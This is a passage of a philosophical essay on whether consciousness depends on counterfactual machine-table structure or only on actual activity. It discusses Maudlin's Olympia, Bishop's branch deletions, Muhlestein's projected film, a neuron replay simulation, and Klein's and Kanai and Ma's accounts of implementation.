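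Putnam had replied to a different complaint about counterfactuals. He considered whether the rock would have stayed out of the second state if it had not been in the first, and answered that such claims depend on vague judgments about which possible worlds are most similar to ours. Chalmers requires that the system go on to the right next state however it came to be in its current one, just as a law of nature holds wherever its conditions are met. This requirement does not depend on judgments about which worlds are most similar. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop gives up Putnam's full claim and defends a weaker one about the trace of a single run.

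### Why the full table is not enough by itself

Chalmers then repairs Putnam's argument, showing that some automata have tables so simple that a rock can satisfy every row. For an automaton without inputs, the rock needs a clock and a dial. The clock is a part that steps reliably through a sequence whatever its surroundings do. The dial is a part, such as a mark on the surface, that stays wherever someone sets it.

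The light without a sensor could have a fourth state, flashing, which leads to red and never occurs on the actual run. With the dial at 1, the successive clock states are labelled red, green, amber and so on, as before. With the dial at 2, the first clock state is labelled flashing, the second red and the third green. So if the rock had been flashing, it would have gone to red.

Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are the wrong way to describe a mind. Their states form unbranching paths that end in loops, and a wind-up toy could follow one. But people could have acted differently if the world had gone slightly differently. This is true even of someone blind, deaf and paralysed, since the visual cortex would still respond if something stimulated it.

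Adding inputs helps less than one would expect. Suppose a system records every input it receives, so that each history of inputs leaves it in a different physical state. The rock's third stage then comes in two versions, one for each signal, which we can label amber and green. In general, a system with such a record and a dial implements *every* automaton that has the same inputs and outputs as it does. In Chalmers's example, one machine outputs zero whatever it receives, while another takes a number, works out at length whether it is prime, and outputs zero either way. With a record and a dial attached, the first machine implements the second. Likewise, two people who would behave alike in all circumstances would implement the same automata if each carried a video camera and a dial. Functionalism would then be close to behaviourism, the view that having a mind is just being disposed to behave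 in certain ways.

### States made of separate parts

Chalmers's solution is to change what counts as a state. In a *combinatorial-state automaton*, a state is a list of components, each with its own value. The rules fix each component's next value from the old values and the input. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* describes a Turing machine this way. One component is the head's internal state, and each square of the tape has a component that gives the symbol on it and whether the head is there. A physical system implements the automaton if its states divide into matching parts, each in a separate region, and every combination of values and inputs reliably leads to the combination the rules require.

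A two-digit binary counter shows why the regions have to be separate. It cycles through 00, 01, 10 and 11. A pointer moving around a dial with four positions also passes through four states in order, and we could read both digits off its position, but the device doesn't have a separate part for each digit. A counter with two wheels does, and its left wheel turns because of where the right wheel is. If we allowed overlapping regions, the condition would be no harder to meet than the one for unstructured states, and the record-keeping trick would work again.

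The condition also covers combinations of values that no ordinary run produces, including some that an interchange intervention can create.

An automaton with 1,000 components, each with ten possible values, has 10^1000 combined states, and each must lead to a specified successor. Chalmers puts the chance that an arbitrary set of physical states meets all these constraints at less than one in (10^1000)^(10^1000). This figure is less decisive than it looks because it assumes the physical states have already been matched to the automaton's, while Putnam can choose from an enormous number of labellings after seeing what the rock does.

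A better argument in the 1996 paper concerns what a physical system would need in order to count as running the program only through a choice of labels. Each component would need a record of all the components, not just its own past, because its next value usually has to depend on the others too. With three components, every record triples in length at each step, and after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10^47 times as long as at the start. A system with as many components as a brain would outgrow the universe within a fraction of a second. No physical system we could encounter can therefore qualify in this way, whatever labels someone picks.

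Such a system is still logically possible. Chalmers thinks a better definition would exclude it, perhaps by requiring one uniform mechanism behind each transition, but he leaves the details open. He also suspects that requiring separate regions is too strict, since a computer with virtual memory moves a variable from place to place.

### What follows for Olympia

On this view, Olympia has the toothache and the bare armature does not. The functionalist rejects the third step of Maudlin's argument, that removing the idle copies of Klara leaves the experience unchanged. The functionalist also rejects the supervenience thesis as Maudlin states it, and can replace it with the claim that experience at a time depends on the whole physical state of the system at that time, including its idle parts.

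This replacement keeps much of the thesis's appeal. Physically identical brains still have identical experiences. Pains still happen at particular times, because dispositions also exist at particular times. At 12:05, for example, the chains either are or aren't strong enough to pull out a block. Maudlin's evidence from brain stimulation and brain recordings doesn't favour either version, since the activity changes while the wiring stays much the same. Telling the two apart would require changing the wiring while keeping the activity fixed. Maudlin describes such a case, the severed synapse, but only as a thought experiment.

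Chalmers's account commits him to something like this reply, but he doesn't develop it. In a footnote on Olympia in the 1996 paper, he grants that the question is interesting, points out that such counterfactuals are part of what computational organisation is, and leaves the argument for another occasion.

Read strictly, his definition also causes a problem for Olympia as Maudlin built it. The machine's internal state and the head's location are supposed to be separate components, but while the armature is running, its position determines both, as with the pointer and the two digits. Maudlin could fix this by adding a second pointer to represent the internal state and a frozen copy of Klara for every pairing of pointer and armature positions. If the two positions ever failed to match, the copy for that pairing would start up. The new machine would have one more small moving part and far more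 idle machinery, so the stricter definition increases the contrast that bothers Maudlin.

A requirement of one uniform mechanism might be harder for Olympia to meet, because sometimes the armature carries out a transition and sometimes a copy of Klara does. However, Chalmers suggests that requirement to deal with the exploding record-keepers and doesn't apply it to Olympia.

### Hardcastle's reply

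Hardcastle thinks a functionalist can keep the supervenience thesis by using her distinction between a particular computation and the algorithm it belongs to. She says that having a particular conscious state is just exhibiting the right input-output pair, while being a conscious system also requires the right responses to other inputs.

This does answer the case of the second block. When someone hangs the metal between the gears, Olympia keeps the same toothache but stops being a conscious system. The metal changes only how we should classify Olympia, and a classification can depend on idle parts without any mystery. A machine can likewise stop being a working multiplier between one multiplication and the next.

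It is odd, though, that something could have a toothache without being a conscious system. Tying experiences to single input-output pairs also raises a more serious problem. Given 2 and 2, an adding machine and a multiplying machine both return 4. Hardcastle accepts that one pair can fit many algorithms, and in arithmetic this is harmless because the same event can be a case of both adding and multiplying. But suppose one program produces a toothache on some run, and another produces a tickle on a run with the same input and output. Something has to determine which one a system feels. If the program does, its idle parts matter to experience again. If the physical activity does, as Hardcastle's remark about neurons firing in the correct order suggests, which program is running makes no difference to what the system feels. Her reply saves the supervenience thesis by no longer requiring the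 full table for experience.

### The untouched piece of metal

Anyone who keeps the condition has to say that hanging the metal between the gears ends the pain. Campero and colleagues list triviality and counterfactuals as a single objection to computational functionalism. The two are closely connected, because the requirement that stops a rock from counting as running the program also makes the metal relevant to whether there is pain.

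Chalmers gives a positive argument for tying experience to organisation. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, he uses "causal topology" for the pattern of interaction among a system's parts, whatever the parts are made of. If a brain and a silicon system shared a topology but had different experiences, then gradually turning one into the other would have to produce two systems that differ in experience but in less than a tenth of their parts. Chalmers then imagines both versions of the differing circuit in one head, with a switch between them. Flipping the switch might turn an experience of red into one of blue, but the system couldn't notice, because everything it does and would do stays the same. Chalmers finds this absurd and concludes that systems with the same topology have the same experiences.

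Chalmers's argument supports the claim that preserving the whole table preserves the experience. It gives no reason to think that losing an unused row would end the experience, and it may even suggest that it wouldn't. If someone slid the metal in and out of the gears while the armature crossed, the full-table view implies that the toothache would come and go, though nothing that happened in Olympia would reflect this. A functionalist can reply that the metal changes the topology and the switch doesn't, since with the metal in place Olympia would jam if the tape were different. But Chalmers's argument is persuasive because it seems that a change in experience should be able to show up somewhere, and here it could show up only on runs that don't happen.

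Also, no real system satisfies the full table. A blow to the head or a lack of oxygen will stop a brain from making the right transitions. Chalmers allows for this by requiring the right transition in "all (or perhaps most)" situations, which leaves open how many exceptions are too many. In *The Conscious Mind*, he argues against the idea that consciousness appears at a particular level of complexity. He accepts that there can be borderline cases of baldness, but finds borderline cases of consciousness much less plausible. The same reasoning applies to exceptions. If a machine with 40 faulty rows has a toothache and one with 41 doesn't, the cutoff looks arbitrary, and we can't easily call the cases near it borderline.

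Part of this problem goes away if a toothache depends on a fairly coarse program. Any complex system also implements many simpler computations, and a fault in one row doesn't affect the ones that don't use that row. A coarse program doesn't help when the metal hangs in every copy of Klara, because then the only computation left is the armature's constant function.

A functionalist might try to show that idle parts contribute to what happens. Chalmers asks whether a thermostat sitting in a constant state could have an experience. He doesn't know. His intuition is that experience needs some sort of activity, but he adds that there may be no fundamental difference between active and passive causes. If so, the wooden blocks that keep the gears from turning might count as causes too. The second block wouldn't, because it touches nothing and holds nothing in place.

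The best reply is that the metal can prevent the pain without influencing the rest of the machine. Maudlin asks how the rest of the system could "know" that the second blocks are there, which seems to assume that such an influence is needed. But a man becomes an uncle when his sister has a child on another continent, before any signal reaches him, because the birth is part of what makes him an uncle. In the same way, the absence of the metal is part of what makes Olympia a machine that runs the program, and on this view having the toothache consists in running the program. The comparison is imperfect, since being an uncle is a relation to someone else and a toothache seems to be complete in the person who has it. Still, the metal is inside Olympia, so the functionalist doesn't need to make the pain depend on anything outside the machine.

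Maudlin answers that even if we give up the supervenience thesis, it remains inexplicable that an isolated piece of metal should matter. He is right that the reply doesn't explain why pain should consist in having the right dispositions. But he gives no weight to the strangeness of conscious water pipes, so he can't consistently treat the strangeness of the metal as decisive by itself. The metal's strangeness carries more weight than that of the pipes because we normally explain an event by what acted to produce it, and the metal didn't act. The functionalist has to make an exception for experience, on the grounds that the rock would otherwise count as running the program. This reason holds only if no weaker requirement would exclude the rock.

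## The view that only actual activity counts

The alternative is to keep the supervenience thesis. On this view, a present experience does not depend on the untouched piece of metal or on what the system would have done with another input.

St Jules (2022), in *Consciousness, counterfactual robustness and absurdity*, argues for this view by imagining a torture victim in whose brain all the neurons that happen to be silent disappear. Those neurons weren't affecting any others, so the victim goes on screaming and begging exactly as before. If unused neurons matter to consciousness, the screams might now come from someone who feels nothing. St Jules calls this "spooky action from alternate histories". Since the victim's reports also stay the same, no experiment that relies on what people say or do could show whether the pain had disappeared or remained.

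Derek Shiller objects to St Jules that a silent neuron is still present, and that a neuron does something by staying silent, just as it does by firing. St Jules answers that empty space in the neuron's place would have had the same effect. Shiller then imagines a brain whose neurons come into existence just in time to pass on a signal and then vanish. St Jules accepts that this brain would be conscious too, as long as the signals get through. The answer is consistent, but it means that very little of a brain has to exist at any given moment.

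Another commenter imagines that someone predicts everything a person will do, then hides cameras and a bomb that goes off if the person does anything else. The person can no longer respond properly to a different situation, although nobody has touched them. A functionalist can say that the bomb isn't part of the person, and that only what the brain would do if left alone matters. This reply requires a line between a system and its surroundings, which gets harder to draw as the device moves closer to the neurons.

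### Deleting unused transitions

Bishop asks when the experience would disappear if we removed the unused counterfactuals one at a time. He starts from the fact that a machine with a known input follows a single path through its table. For example, if we know when the signal to the traffic light will be on, a fixed list of colours can replace the table.

Suppose a robot's program copies, in fine detail, the functional organisation of something conscious. A red square stays in front of the robot's camera, and the robot keeps reporting the colour. One by one, we replace the program's branching points with a direct step to the state that this input leads to. The final robot goes through the same states as the original, but would do so whatever was in front of it. If the original sees bright red and the final one sees nothing, the experience must change somewhere along the way. But each robot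 differs from the one before it only in lacking some states that the earlier robot never entered. Bishop finds it implausible that this could matter, and concludes that the final robot has the same experience as the first.

Bishop's argument is better than the old argument it may resemble, in which a single grain of sand must be a heap because removing one grain never turns a heap into something else. Removing a grain makes a small difference, and small differences add up, whereas Bishop holds that deleting an unused branch makes no difference at all. However, this claim is just the supervenience thesis applied to each deletion. Someone who already rejects that thesis can say that the experience fades a little each time, even though the robot goes on reporting bright red.

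Chalmers objects that the final robot, unlike the first, isn't sensitive to its input. Bishop replies by imagining that the link between the first robot's camera and its image memory breaks, so that the memory always holds a red square. The robot now says "red" whatever is in front of it, but Bishop argues that its experience should be the same because its program is the same and reads the same numbers. This example isn't enough to answer the objection. The damaged robot no longer responds to what is in front of it, but its program, unlike the truncated one, would still respond correctly if the numbers in memory changed.

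Ron Chrisley's *Counterfactual Computational Vehicles of Consciousness* (2006) defends computational explanations against Bishop. According to Bishop, Chrisley objects that robots that would behave differently must also differ physically, and that the deletions remove instructions the original robot actually carries out, namely the tests that decide which branch to take.

Bishop (2009), in *A Cognitive Computation Fallacy?*, answers with two compilers, programs that translate source code into processor instructions. The robot is now in a virtual world, and both compilers use advance information that it will see only a red square. Compiler A works out the test results ahead of time and deletes the tests along with the unused branches. Compiler B keeps every test and deletes only the code that would have run if a test had come out the other way. Bishop grants that his opponents can still object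 to A. With B, the processor executes exactly the same instructions as before the deletions, so by the supervenience thesis the experience is the same.

Compiler B gives us good reason to think that unused branches don't matter, but it doesn't support Bishop's final conclusion. He argues that if the robot is conscious, any open physical system is too, because a rock can go through the same sequence of states under Putnam's labelling. The robot that B produces still reads its memory, performs every test and acts on the results. The rock does none of this, so their activity differs, and the supervenience thesis doesn't determine whether they have the same experience. Bishop also needs the premise that only the order of the labelled states matters. He takes it from the functionalist idea that the hardware is irrelevant, but the causal links between a system's parts can matter even if its hardware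 doesn't.

### A film projected onto the original

Muhlestein (2013), in *Counterfactuals, Computation, and Consciousness*, removes counterfactuals without deleting anything. A brain emulation called Woody runs on an enormous grid of identical cells that follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life. Each cell has a light, detectors for light from its eight neighbours, and a logic unit that turns the cell's light on if exactly three neighbours are lit, leaves it unchanged if exactly two are lit, and otherwise turns it off. Woody takes random numbers from a fixed table, so a run repeats exactly if the experimenters reset the grid and supply the same inputs. They feed in the smell of roses and ask Woody whether he is conscious and smells anything. He says he is conscious and smells a lovely rose.

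The experimenters film the lights, reset the grid, and run it again while projecting the film onto it. The projector's light falls only on cells that are lit anyway, and every detector and logic unit does the same thing as before. But a cell under the projector can no longer signal "off", because stray light from the projector would still reach its neighbours. Cells that are dark in the film can still signal either way, so the projector removes only some of the counterfactuals, but enough that a different input would soon turn the whole pattern into nonsense.

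Muhlestein then adds a device that checks the inputs and turns the projector off if any of them is new. This restores the counterfactuals, as the copies of Klara do for Olympia, although the checker takes no part in the computation. The experimenters could also restore them by promising to turn the projector off before changing the inputs, but then whether Woody is conscious would depend on whether they keep their promises.

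A functionalist can reply that the projector, like the bomb, is outside Woody, and that Woody's own cells have kept all their dispositions. On this view, Woody is conscious throughout, and promises don't matter. But the answer then depends on where we draw Woody's boundary, which the physics of the run doesn't determine.

The case also doesn't quite fit the supervenience thesis, because the projector adds light. Muhlestein suggests halving the cells' own output while the projector is on to keep the total brightness the same, but half of the light would still come from a new source. A device that added nothing would make a cleaner case.

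### The replay simulation

Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, simulated a device of this kind using NEURON, a program that models the electrical behaviour of nerve cells. Their artificial "brain" has five identical cortical neurons, labelled a to e, and two input nodes that stand in for the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eyes and the visual cortex. Each cortical neuron has sodium, potassium and leak channels, and receives connections from the three neurons before it in a ring. To prevent runaway activity, a connection between cortical neurons loses half its strength after each spike and recovers with a time constant of one second.

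Green light switches on both input nodes, which drive neurons a and b, and all five neurons fire. Red light switches on only the node for b, and blue light only the node for a. One active neuron isn't enough to set off the others.

The researchers recorded every cortical neuron's voltage under green light and then replayed the recording into the same neurons. One way to do this is to overwrite each neuron's voltage and ignore its inputs, which effectively cuts the connections. They mainly used a simulated voltage clamp, which compares each neuron's voltage with the green recording and injects current only when the two differ.

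| Light shown | Clamp | Current from the clamp | Neurons that fire | Neurons that would fire under blue light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Off | None | All five | Only a |
| None | On | Replaces the missing input to a and b | All five | All five |
| Red | On | Replaces the missing input to a | All five | All five |
| Green | On | None | All five | All five |

In the last row, the clamp is on but does nothing. The neurons drive one another as they do in the first row, but they can now have only green activity. Gidon and colleagues call the clamp a "counterfactual eraser". They argue that it is part of the computation even when idle, because a different light would reveal that the system now follows different rules. They contrast it with green glasses, which also make every input green but don't change the cortex's computation. Bishop's broken camera link resembles the glasses, so it doesn't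 help him against an opponent who thinks the internal computation matters.

Gidon and colleagues conclude that a functionalist must accept that doing nothing to a brain can alter or even abolish its consciousness, and they take this as a reason to doubt that consciousness comes from computation. They still suggest that "natural" counterfactuals might be fundamental. These belong to the brain's composition, structure and dynamics, and can't be erased without physically changing the brain. They also discuss integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to what a system's parts *could* do to one another. On that theory, a brain can be conscious while all its neurons are silent, and the idle clamp greatly reduces consciousness. They don't consider this a formal objection to the theory, because the clamp changes the system itself, even though its activity stays the same.

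The simulation doesn't measure experience, and its computation on colours stands in for whatever larger computation a reader thinks is conscious. We could also have predicted the main result, because if a run repeats exactly, each neuron's voltage equals its target and the clamp has no differences to correct. The simulation shows that such a device is coherent and makes it easier to think about. The further inference about consciousness depends entirely on the intuition that an idle device can't matter, and simulating a billion neurons wouldn't strengthen that inference.

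The result is also harder to apply to living brains than the researchers suggest. Real neurons are noisy, so no two runs are identical. The researchers say a replay would cancel the new noise and restore the recorded noise, but then the clamp would be injecting current constantly, so the case in which it does nothing would never occur.

### Could a recording be conscious?

Someone who finds these cases persuasive can give up computational functionalism, as Maudlin, Bishop and Muhlestein do. Bishop notes that his argument doesn't target theories that identify experience with a physical process. Muhlestein admits that rejecting computationalism leaves a puzzle. We might one day build a Woody that answered every question about its experience as the original person would, and we would have to say that it had no experience. According to Percy (2024), a computational theory has to weaken its causal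 relevance, its neutrality about hardware, or its ability to avoid implying that consciousness is almost everywhere. Percy leaves open that some complex algorithms might escape this choice, but not any specified so far.

Someone who gives up functionalism still has to say what counts as activity, and recordings test the answer. A film in a drawer doesn't count, because nothing is happening in it. The replay that overwrites each neuron's voltage is harder to rule out, because every neuron does exactly what it did in the original run. If activity is just what each part does at each moment, the replay has the original experience. But the neurons no longer affect one another, so it shouldn't matter where they are. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, had already imagined recording every neuron in a conscious brain and playing the activity back. They followed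 this reasoning to the conclusion that disconnected, scattered neurons might together have an experience, which they regard as absurd. It is also unclear why these neurons should share an experience with each other but not with any others that happen to be firing.

*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* excludes recordings because a change to one of their intermediate states doesn't spread as it would in the original. Someone who thinks only actual activity counts can't use this reason, because it depends on what would happen if a change were made that nobody makes. They can instead point to a difference in what actually caused the neurons to fire. In the original run, neurons fired because other neurons did, while in the overwriting replay they fired because of the electrode.

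Tying experience to actual causal processes gives sensible answers in most of these cases. The cortex under an idle clamp keeps its experience, and the overwritten cortex loses it. Olympia's armature has no toothache unless knocking out stoppers in a row is the right kind of process. Muhlestein also suggests switching off some of Woody's cells and letting the projector supply their light. Doing this to one cell after another would gradually turn Woody into a film. In this case it makes sense that experience would fade, because each step removes an interaction that was actually taking place.

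St Jules, who leans towards a view of this kind, worries that it makes walls conscious. A human brain produces at most about 10^14 neuron firings per second, while a litre of water contains at least 10^25 atoms, all pushing on one another. Some set of those interactions might have the same pattern as the neuron firings in a second of torture. Shiller replies that picking out such a set would probably require gerrymandering the states. St Jules partly agrees, because a force between two particles often isn't responsible for the state that is supposed to represent firing. Requiring real causes therefore excludes many of the labellings that Putnam's argument allows, but nobody has shown that it excludes all of them.

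### Causes and counterfactuals

This approach relies heavily on the word "because". David Lewis proposed in 1973 that causation consists in counterfactual dependence, which means roughly that one event causes another if the second wouldn't have happened without the first. If he is right, a view that counts only actual causes still depends on counterfactuals.

The idle clamp is a problem for the simplest version of this idea. Under green light, spikes from a and b make neuron c fire. Without a's spike, the clamp would have supplied the missing current, and c would have fired anyway. By the simple test, a's spike didn't cause c to fire, even though c received current from a and none from the clamp. Harry Frankfurt used a similar set-up in 1969 to argue about moral responsibility. In his example, a device in Jones's brain would force him to commit an immoral act if he changed his mind, but he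 doesn't, so the device stays idle. Frankfurt held Jones responsible, and it is natural to add that Jones's own decision caused the act.

Gidon and colleagues say they rely on a mechanistic idea of causation, not Lewis's. One such idea is that a cause has to pass something physical to its effect, such as current or light. That gives the right answer about a and c, but it has trouble with the influence of inactive parts. In the Game of Life, a dark cell lights up only if three of its neighbours are lit and the other five are dark. The five dark cells send it nothing, yet if one of them had been lit, the cell would have stayed dark. Leaving them out omits much of what determined the cell's next state, but including them seems to require the counterfactual. Including them also risks counting too much as a cause, as the commenter who proposed the bomb points out, because every cell on an entirely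 dark grid would then be acting on its neighbours. The same difficulty arises in brains, since a neuron can fire because another neuron has stopped inhibiting it.

A better test is to hold the clamp's current at zero, its actual value, and check whether c would have fired without the spike from a. It wouldn't have, so a's spike was a cause. This test still uses a counterfactual, but one about the neurons that took part in the run, not about what the clamp would have done. The view therefore seems to need some counterfactuals, unless it leaves out the contribution of silence. Someone who holds it can still deny that Olympia's idle copies matter, as *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* also aims to do.

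### What interchange tests would measure

An interchange intervention produces a run that wouldn't otherwise have happened. On this view, the intervention can help identify the process behind an ordinary run by revealing the network's causal structure, but success on other inputs isn't part of what would make that ordinary run conscious.

When the small same-different network runs on (1, 1, 1, 0), units H1 and H2 are both 0. If we cut every connection leading out of them, all the units keep their values and the output is still 0.01. But the network now computes its output as if the first pair matched, whatever that pair contains. Interchange-intervention accuracy for B1 drops from 100% to 50%, because a swap succeeds only if the source's first pair matches. If the original run had involved an experience, the run after the cut would involve it too.

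This assumes that activity means the values of the units. On an ordinary chip, an inactive unit is a stored zero that the processor still multiplies by a weight, so changing the weight changes what the transistors do. Someone who thinks only actual activity counts would have to say which level matters. At the level of units, a researcher could use swaps to learn which units can affect which others, then check which of those connections carried a signal on a given run. The 128 swaps that fail after the cut would be irrelevant to whether that run was conscious.

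## The view that counterfactuals count when active parts carry them

A functionalist can also require that the same parts supply both the right activity and the right counterfactuals. An ordinary adding machine meets this requirement, because the gears that turn when it adds 1 to 3 would have turned differently if one of the numbers had been 5. Olympia doesn't meet it, because the armature produces the activity while the frozen copies of Klara make the counterfactuals true.

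Maudlin comes close to this view. In a footnote, he writes that a theory must consider the active causal connections between parts of the brain as well as the counterfactual ones. He also contrasts computationalists with functionalists who define mental states by their causal roles. The blocked machinery plays no causal role in anything Olympia does on the chosen run, so a causal-role functionalist can say that hanging metal between its gears makes no difference. Maudlin finds this position much more plausible. People who require active parts differ from him mainly in thinking that a theory with this requirement can still be computational.

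### An input that does something

Eric Barnes, in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, requires the input to be an active cause of the computing. On the run from 3, Klara drains the units trough because it is full. Olympia's armature drains the same trough whatever the water level, because the builder left a rod sticking out. By this standard, Olympia isn't computing on the chosen run, so it is not a counterexample to the claim that running the right program is sufficient for a toothache.

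This view depends heavily on what "active" means. When the latch at a full trough opens, the water holds up the float, which would otherwise drop and start one of the copies. So the armature finishes its trip partly because the water pushes on the float. Barnes could reply that the water only allows the armature to continue, whereas in Klara it starts the next movement.

An active input still isn't enough. Suppose someone rebuilds Olympia so that water draining from a trough turns a wheel that carries the armature to the next trough. On the run from 3, the water in the units trough now moves the armature to the twos, and the water there moves it to the fours. The input is an active cause of what happens. But if the twos trough had been empty, a float would still have dropped and a copy of Klara would still have taken over. The rebuilt machine responds to a full trough itself but depends on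 an idle copy to respond to an empty one. To exclude this machine, we would have to require that whatever responds to the actual input would also have responded to a different one.

### Running a program on some inputs

Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, states Maudlin's difficulty this way: "Consciousness supervenes on activity; computation supervenes on structure." If both claims are true, conscious states can't depend on computational ones. Klein rejects the second claim. On his dispositional theory, computational activity depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material doing the computing. Extra structure is therefore unnecessary, and a system can implement a program on some inputs without implementing it on all of them.

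A disposition is a tendency to respond to a trigger in a certain way. Fragility is the usual example. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, even though it wouldn't break if someone dropped the box. If implementation depends on dispositions, an outside obstacle doesn't have to matter. The neurons under an idle clamp keep their tendency to respond to one another, even though the clamp would override it if the light were different.

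Allowing for partial implementation also helps with broken machines. Suppose someone leaves a piece of metal on the track that Klara's head runs along, just past the fours trough. Klara still adds 1 correctly to every number from 0 to 6, but on 7 it has to carry into the eights, and the head hits the metal. A strict defender of the full machine table has to say that Klara no longer runs the program at all. Klein can say that Klara runs it on 3 and not on 7. On his view a faulty row affects only the runs that use it, so nobody has to decide how many faulty rows would eliminate an experience such as a toothache.

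This may look too generous. If a machine can implement a program on a single input, the bare armature might seem to implement the adding program on 3, since it turns 3 into 4. The natural answer is that a disposition needs a trigger. Klara's gears move as they do because the float is up, while nothing in the troughs triggers the armature's movements. So the armature isn't adding, even on the one run where it gets the right answer. This answer needs Barnes's requirement that the input be an active cause, so the two replies work better together.

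In a later chapter on Maudlin, Klein points out that Maudlin's Olympia argument uses a narrow version of computationalism, the claim that some Turing machine can be conscious. On a broader version, being the right kind of computer is enough, and computers are physical things. Klein's example of a physical computation is a video game. The broader version allows conditions on how a machine's parts work, which a machine table doesn't specify. But it also means that two machines with the same table can differ in whether they feel anything, which many computational functionalists wanted to rule out.

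### Kanai and Ma's definition

Ryota Kanai and Shuqin Ma work out the most detailed version in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*. Assuming that experience depends on computational organisation, they ask what a simulated brain would need to share with a biological one to have the same experiences. Their mathematics covers deterministic systems with finitely many states and discrete time steps.

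They begin with a partition, which sorts a system's physical states into groups and treats each group as one computational state. For example, all the voltages at which a memory cell stores a 1 could form one group. Write Π(x) for the group that contains the physical state x. The partition is *intrinsic* if it meets five conditions:

- Physical processes inside the system take it from one group to the next.
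- Interventions change those transitions, and what an observer can measure, in systematic and lawful ways.
- Renaming the system's variables leaves the structure as it was.
- The groups differ in their causal roles, whatever an observer takes them to mean.
- The current group, the intervention and the incoming input together determine the next group.

The last condition has a simple form. Let Φ(x, a, w) be the physical state that follows x under intervention a and input w, and let Δ be the rule for moving between groups. Then

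Δ(Π(x), a, w) = Π(Φ(x, a, w)).

This has the same shape as the mirroring condition in causal abstraction, with Π in place of τ.

Now take a target system B, such as a brain, and a candidate M, such as a computer. M realises B's organisation if both have intrinsic partitions and one can pair off their states, interventions, inputs and readouts one to one. A readout, J, is a set of parts that someone could measure together. Call the four pairings h, h_A, h_W and h_J. They have to satisfy

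h(Δ_B(s, a, w)) = Δ_M(h(s), h_A(a), h_W(w))

and

h(Λ_B(s, a, w, J)) = Λ_M(h(s), h_A(a), h_W(w), h_J(J)),

where Λ is the whole series of measurements that J would give, starting from state s. (On the left of the second equation, h translates the measurements.) The first equation makes the two systems move in step. The second makes them match in everything one could measure inside them, under every permitted intervention. M also has to be a working physical system and not a description of one, and it has to include any parts of the body and surroundings that belong to the target.

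Kanai and Ma call this relation intrinsic causal-computational realization. They prove that if experience depends only on this organisation, M and B have the same experiences. As they say themselves, this follows almost immediately from the definitions, so the definitions are what a critic should examine. (They also give an approximate version, since no two real systems match exactly.)

### Four machines with the same output

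Their example has two binary variables, x and y, and a binary input, u. At each step, x takes the old value of y, and y takes the value of x XOR u, which is 1 when exactly one of x and u is 1. The output is x. Nobody supposes that this system is conscious. If x and y both start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0, 0 and 1, it goes through these states:

| Step | Input u | x (the output) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
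| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | none | 1 | 1 |

The *recurrent machine* has one register each for x, y and u, and overwrites the x and y registers at every step. Holding the y register at 1 from step 1 onwards changes the output from 0, 0, 1, 0, 1 to 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. The rules give the same result for the target, so the machine passes this test, as it does the others.

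The *unfolded circuit* has a separate node for each variable at each step (x0, y0, x1, y1 and so on). Each node gets its value once and keeps it. The circuit gives the right output for any series of inputs up to the length it was built for, but no single part of it is y. Reproducing the effect of holding the y register at 1 would require fixing y1, y2 and y3 separately. Kanai and Ma conclude that the interventions on the two machines can't be matched one to one, so the circuit does not realise the target if the target includes a lasting part for y. They leave open whether lasting parts matter for consciousness.

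The *lookup table* stores the right output for every possible history of inputs. It grows quickly, since there are about a million histories of just 20 inputs, but an ideal table never gives a wrong output. However, it has no part that could be set to x = 1 and would then affect y in the right way. Someone could label some of its addresses "x", but changing their contents wouldn't have the right effects. A table built with parts that did update one another like x and y would pass, but it would no longer be only a lookup table.

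The *trace player* stores the outputs of one run (0, 0, 1, 0, 1) and displays them in order. If the first input had been 0, the output at step 2 should have been 0, but the player would still show 1.

| Machine | Right output on the recorded run | Right output on other inputs | Right response to changing x or y at one step | One lasting part per variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent machine | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
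| Unfolded circuit | Yes | Yes, up to its length | Yes | No |
| Lookup table | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Trace player | Yes | No | No | No |

Kanai and Ma's earlier theory, Canonical Functionalism, defined a system's states by the outputs they would produce under every future input. That definition did not distinguish the recurrent machine from an ideal lookup table, so Kanai and Ma now require matching internal interventions.

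The case against the table is stronger than the case against the unfolded circuit. If someone changes y at a single step, the circuit responds just as the recurrent machine does, because it has a node for y at that step. The two respond differently only when someone holds y fixed over several steps, and only if fixing the nodes for those steps together doesn't count as one intervention. A computer with virtual memory can store y at a different address each time it updates it, so its hardware resembles the unfolded circuit even though its program resembles the recurrent machine. Kanai and Ma allow organisation at the program's level to count, so they would need to explain why y can be scattered across addresses in the computer but not across nodes in the circuit.

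### The reply to Olympia

To deal with Olympia, Kanai and Ma add that the components carrying a system's counterfactuals must be "load-bearing in the system's actual dynamics". The machine reads and writes the y register at every step of the actual run, and testing what would happen if y were different would mean changing that same register. The register therefore helps produce the present state and also makes the counterfactual true. A backup device that would take over in other circumstances doesn't count.

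They then get the parts of Olympia backwards, calling the armature idle and writing that removing it would leave the present dynamics untouched. In Maudlin's construction, the armature makes every change to the troughs on the chosen run, and the copies of Klara are idle.

With the names corrected, the reply still works as Kanai and Ma intend. The copies don't count, so the counterfactuals they support don't count either. The remaining armature does the same thing whatever the troughs hold, so Olympia doesn't realise the toothache program and has no toothache. Hanging metal between the gears of the copies doesn't change this, because the copies were never part of the relevant organisation. Kanai and Ma can keep the supervenience thesis in this case and reject the first step of Maudlin's argument, that Olympia is running the program in the sense sufficient for experience.

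However, the definition of an intrinsic partition doesn't exclude idle parts. Kanai and Ma say that an idle component fails the conditions on interventions and on renaming, but an idle copy of Klara meets both. If someone pulls out its wooden block, the copy starts running and fills and drains troughs lawfully, and renaming its gears makes no difference. With the extra metal in place, the copy would fail the condition on interventions, so that condition depends on the difference that was supposed not to matter.

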